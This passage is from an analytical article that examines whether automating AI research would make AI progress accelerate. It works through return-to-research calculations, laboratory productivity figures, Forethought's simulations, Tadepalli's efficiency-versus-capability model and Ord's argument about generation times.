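The loop then accelerates if the research response is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

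The actual figure seems to be lower. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, when the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent, studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit. The index rose 16 points between that model and Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes the product of the three factors 0.56.

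Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The calculation also combines a productivity estimate for one model with the index score of another.

### The same calculation with other inputs

The table changes one or two inputs at a time and keeps the capability response at 6.5. The loop accelerates if its strength is above 1.

| Inputs | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
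| Original values | 0.56 |
| Productivity rose twofold over the 16 points | 0.28 |
| Productivity rose fourfold, but labour has an exponent of one-third | 0.19 |
| A grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.21 |
| A grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| A grows tenfold a year, and labour has an exponent of one-third | 0.39 |
| Research effort doubled over the last four points | 1.13 |

The twofold gain is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The two growth rates for A are also published estimates. The threefold rate covers pre-training at small scale, and the tenfold rate covers improvements at every stage of development. Using the tenfold rate instead of the threefold rate is enough to change the answer.

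The exponent on labour matters just as much. If it is one-third, the value Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's budget, quadrupling productivity raises total research effort by only 59%. The loop then stays well below the threshold even when A grows tenfold a year.

The last row is a hypothetical case in which productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four. The average is still 9% per point, but the recent rate is 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the research response has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A few productivity surveys taken months apart aren't enough to tell how close it is.

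### What the laboratories report about themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. Cunningham and colleagues take the growth as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research.

But this figure measures what OpenAI puts into research, not how much faster its algorithms improve. Suppose AI researchers now account for 10% of research spending, and the compute they use has been growing 100-fold every six months while other inputs triple each year. Total research effort then grows almost sevenfold a year. To keep the return to research at 1, A would also have to grow almost sevenfold a year instead of threefold.

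Anthropic's figures for code have a similar problem. The number of lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Even if we treat this as an eightfold gain in research effort over the same 16 index points, the original return to research gives a loop strength of only 0.84.

By Anthropic's count, the automated share of its research rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published the overall shares but not the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check which kinds of work changed.

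If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people spent all their time on the rest, research would go 35% faster. To make it four times as fast, AI would also have to help people finish the remaining 74% about three times as quickly. That may be possible, but the count of automated tasks doesn't show that it has happened.

### A simulated year of automated research

Davidson and Houlden start from full automation instead in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This increases the supply of research labour 900-fold, while compute stays constant.

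They estimate how much AI progress the company would then make, measured in years at the recent pace:

| Progress | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Recent AI progress came partly from growing compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that compute and software contributed equally, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its usual progress to match three years of overall progress.

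These probabilities assume that the company has already automated all its research and that nobody slows it down to check safety or legal risks. They are not forecasts for a particular date. In a 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median skilled forecaster gave 8%.

The simulation depends on four parameters:

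| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from working in parallel, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. The simulation calculates each doubling time of software from the one before:

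next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

In this simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so every acceleration eventually ends.

A doubling of software means any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. Forethought assumes that this has recently taken three months. A year of overall progress is therefore worth eight doublings, and the median limit is 88 doublings away. Running the formula with different values gives these results, with p at 0.3 and the limit at its median:

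| Initial speed-up | r at the start | Doublings in the first year | Years of recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 35 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 1.2 | 53 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 82 | 10 |

With the median values, the company makes more than four years of progress in the first year. A constant eightfold pace would already give 32 doublings, or four years. The feedback adds only three more doublings, because r drops below 1 after about 15 doublings. The 60% estimate for three years of progress depends mainly on the initial jump and on r staying high enough to prevent a rapid slowdown. Ten years of progress requires both much higher returns and a distant limit.

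### Where the eightfold jump comes from

No one has measured the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden based their estimate mostly on researchers' guesses. Five researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be with 900 times the labour, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, the mean implies that software would improve ten times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a speed-up of 28 times.

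Another group guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. With some further assumptions, this implies a 21-fold speed-up.

One formula implies that 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would make progress about 15 times as fast. The extra researchers speed up progress only 2.8-fold (30^0.3), because many of them duplicate each other's work. Faster thinking helps more, multiplying the speed-up by 5.5 (30^0.5), because it doesn't cause duplication. The formula doesn't limit what labour can achieve with fixed compute, so it may overestimate the speed-up.

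Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements. A median of 2 would have given little more than one year of progress in the first year.

### Six steps to returns of 1.2

The estimate of r starts from research on computer vision and goes through several adjustments:

| Step | r after it |
|---|---|
| Historical estimate for training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
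| Better training makes researchers more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after pre-training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for algorithms suited to larger machines | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before full automation | 1.2 |

The second row assumes that using a doubling of training efficiency to build a better model is as useful as two doublings of the number of copies. The exchange rates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply a range of one to two doublings. With one doubling, the final r would be 0.6.

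The fourth row reduces r by only a quarter to account for experiment compute no longer growing. Ho and Whitfill divide r by three for much the same reason. If we use their correction and keep the other steps the same, r ends at about 0.5, and the first year brings less than a year and a half of progress. So the two groups disagree about acceleration mostly because of the size of this one adjustment, for which neither has experimental evidence.

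Two variants of the simulation gave similar results for three years of progress. In one, the company had to retrain its models from scratch, and in the other, automation arrived gradually. In the gradual version, the chance of ten years of progress within one year rose to 32%. Forethought attributes this to more favourable values for r and for the distance to the limit.

### Human learning as a yardstick

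To estimate how far software can improve, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. They assume that training the first AI system able to automate research will take 10²⁸ operations, which would make human learning 10,000 times as efficient. Both numbers are uncertain, so they use a range of 100 to 1,000,000 for this ratio.

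Human learning could itself be better. They list several possible improvements and guess how much each might save:

| Improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough training data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
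| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The paper lowers the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the paper treats each order of magnitude as a year of progress.

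The first row shows why sample efficiency is a poor guide to this limit. A person who takes in one piece of data per second receives about a billion pieces in 30 years. The brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, which are roughly equivalent to a network's parameters. By the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, the brain is a huge network trained on far too little data. On this view, people learn from very few samples but use far more computation than necessary.

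Forethought reports a calculation that, under the Chinchilla rule, the same performance would take about 30,000 times less computation, with a network of about 500 million parameters and 10 billion data points. Those data points amount to ten times as much experience as a person has, so compute efficiency improves while sample efficiency gets worse. This would be a bad trade for an AI system that learns from research, where each data point might be an expensive experiment.

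The calculation also requires the brain's learning algorithm to be extraordinarily good, because a network of 500 million parameters is only about four times the size of the model in the NanoGPT speedrun. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may not follow the Chinchilla rule, and they call the distance to the limit a massive remaining uncertainty. This uncertainty affects the chance of three years of progress much less than the chance of ten years.

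### When the slower of two kinds of progress decides

In the simulation, a better researcher is equivalent to some number of extra copies of a weaker one. Tadepalli's model instead requires AI systems both to run on less compute over time (efficiency) and to learn new research tasks (capability), and he estimates a separate return for each.

The return for efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. One analysis combines four estimates to get efficiency growth of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. Research labour grows by 0.86 a year on the same scale, so the return is 1.07. Each doubling of research labour therefore brings barely more than one doubling of efficiency.

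He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. He uses 96 tasks that METR timed to estimate how research work is spread across short and long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks. Together these inputs give a return of 3.45 for capability, far above the threshold of 1.

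To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with randomly drawn inputs:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so the loop accelerates | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns that the 49% figure depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of acceleration. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker link, which was true in 80% of the draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

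The four estimates of efficiency growth disagree widely. If we use each one alone, the efficiency return comes out as follows:

| What the estimate measures | Efficiency growth per year | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training compute for language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training compute for computer vision | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
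| Training improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The first row comes closest to what the model needs, because cheaper inference makes it possible to run more AI researchers. But it is based on the prices of a small set of open models over less than two years.

Tadepalli's choice to count only labour as research effort also makes acceleration look more likely. If research effort instead triples each year, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, which includes experiment compute, the efficiency return falls to 0.84. The capability return stays above the threshold, at about 2.7.

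Anthropic's count of automated work is a rough check on capability. Assuming AI can't do any of the remaining work, the share left to people fell from 99% to 74% in five months. With Tadepalli's other inputs, that drop gives a capability return of about 0.96 instead of 3.45. The check probably understates progress because AI already helps with much of the remaining work, and five months is a short period. Still, it suggests that task lengths may make automation look faster than it is inside a laboratory.

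### How often the loop can repeat

These models assume that improvements feed back continuously, so they leave out the time each pass round the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. He shows that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up without limit.

For example, suppose the first generation takes one year, the next half a year, then a third, a quarter and so on. The total time grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite, even if each generation improves it a millionfold. If the times are one year, then a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years. A can then become infinite even if each generation adds the same small amount.

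A shrinking doubling time isn't enough to make A infinite in a finite time. Suppose every generation takes three months, and the first doubles A, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. By the fourth generation, the average doubling time has fallen to about 11 days. But after a year A is 32,768 times its starting value, and it stays finite on every later date.

Ord therefore expects that if growth becomes faster than exponential, it will usually not reach infinity in a finite time. His result limits the shape of the growth curve more than the size of the gains, and it still allows a 32,768-fold gain in a year.

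The generation time casts doubt on the most extreme simulations. In the Forethought example where r is 2.4, software doubles about every five hours at the fastest point. A laboratory probably couldn't test an improvement and start using it that quickly, let alone train a new model.

In the version with retraining, Forethought assumes that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and that the company gives up some of its software gains to shorten training. The chance of ten years of progress is still about the same, at 19%. But if training, testing or deployment has a minimum duration, as Ord expects, that estimate is too high. A minimum duration would affect the median example less, because its doublings never take much less than nine days.

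### Adding chips and revenue

The analysis so far has held the supply of compute fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the economic loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips, and combines it with feedback between fields of research. In the paper's simulation, if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

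Ord's argument is a reason not to take the infinity literally. But in the simulation, a loop too weak to accelerate through software alone can still accelerate with help from the rest of the economy. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the simulation, provided that AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

We can illustrate the effect with Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, which adds up the strengths of the separate loops. In their calibration, the software loop has a strength of 0.56. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points on the ECI, and this improvement alone triples its budget. Spending the extra money on training compute adds about 0.48. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, buying more of it for experiments and AI researchers adds another 0.32. With the software loop, the total is about 1.4, so progress accelerates.

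The budget figures are invented, and the assumption that better models caused all the growth overstates their effect. Laboratories fund most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on expectations as well as on what their models can do.

Hardware also takes longer to improve than software. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* predicts that AI will automate the software loop first and chip production last, because new chip factories take so long to build. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates that the later loops are more likely to sustain acceleration by themselves, with a chance of about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

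Companies also need data centres to house the chips, and Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They warn that AI investment could outgrow what the economy can afford if AI doesn't raise productivity quickly enough.
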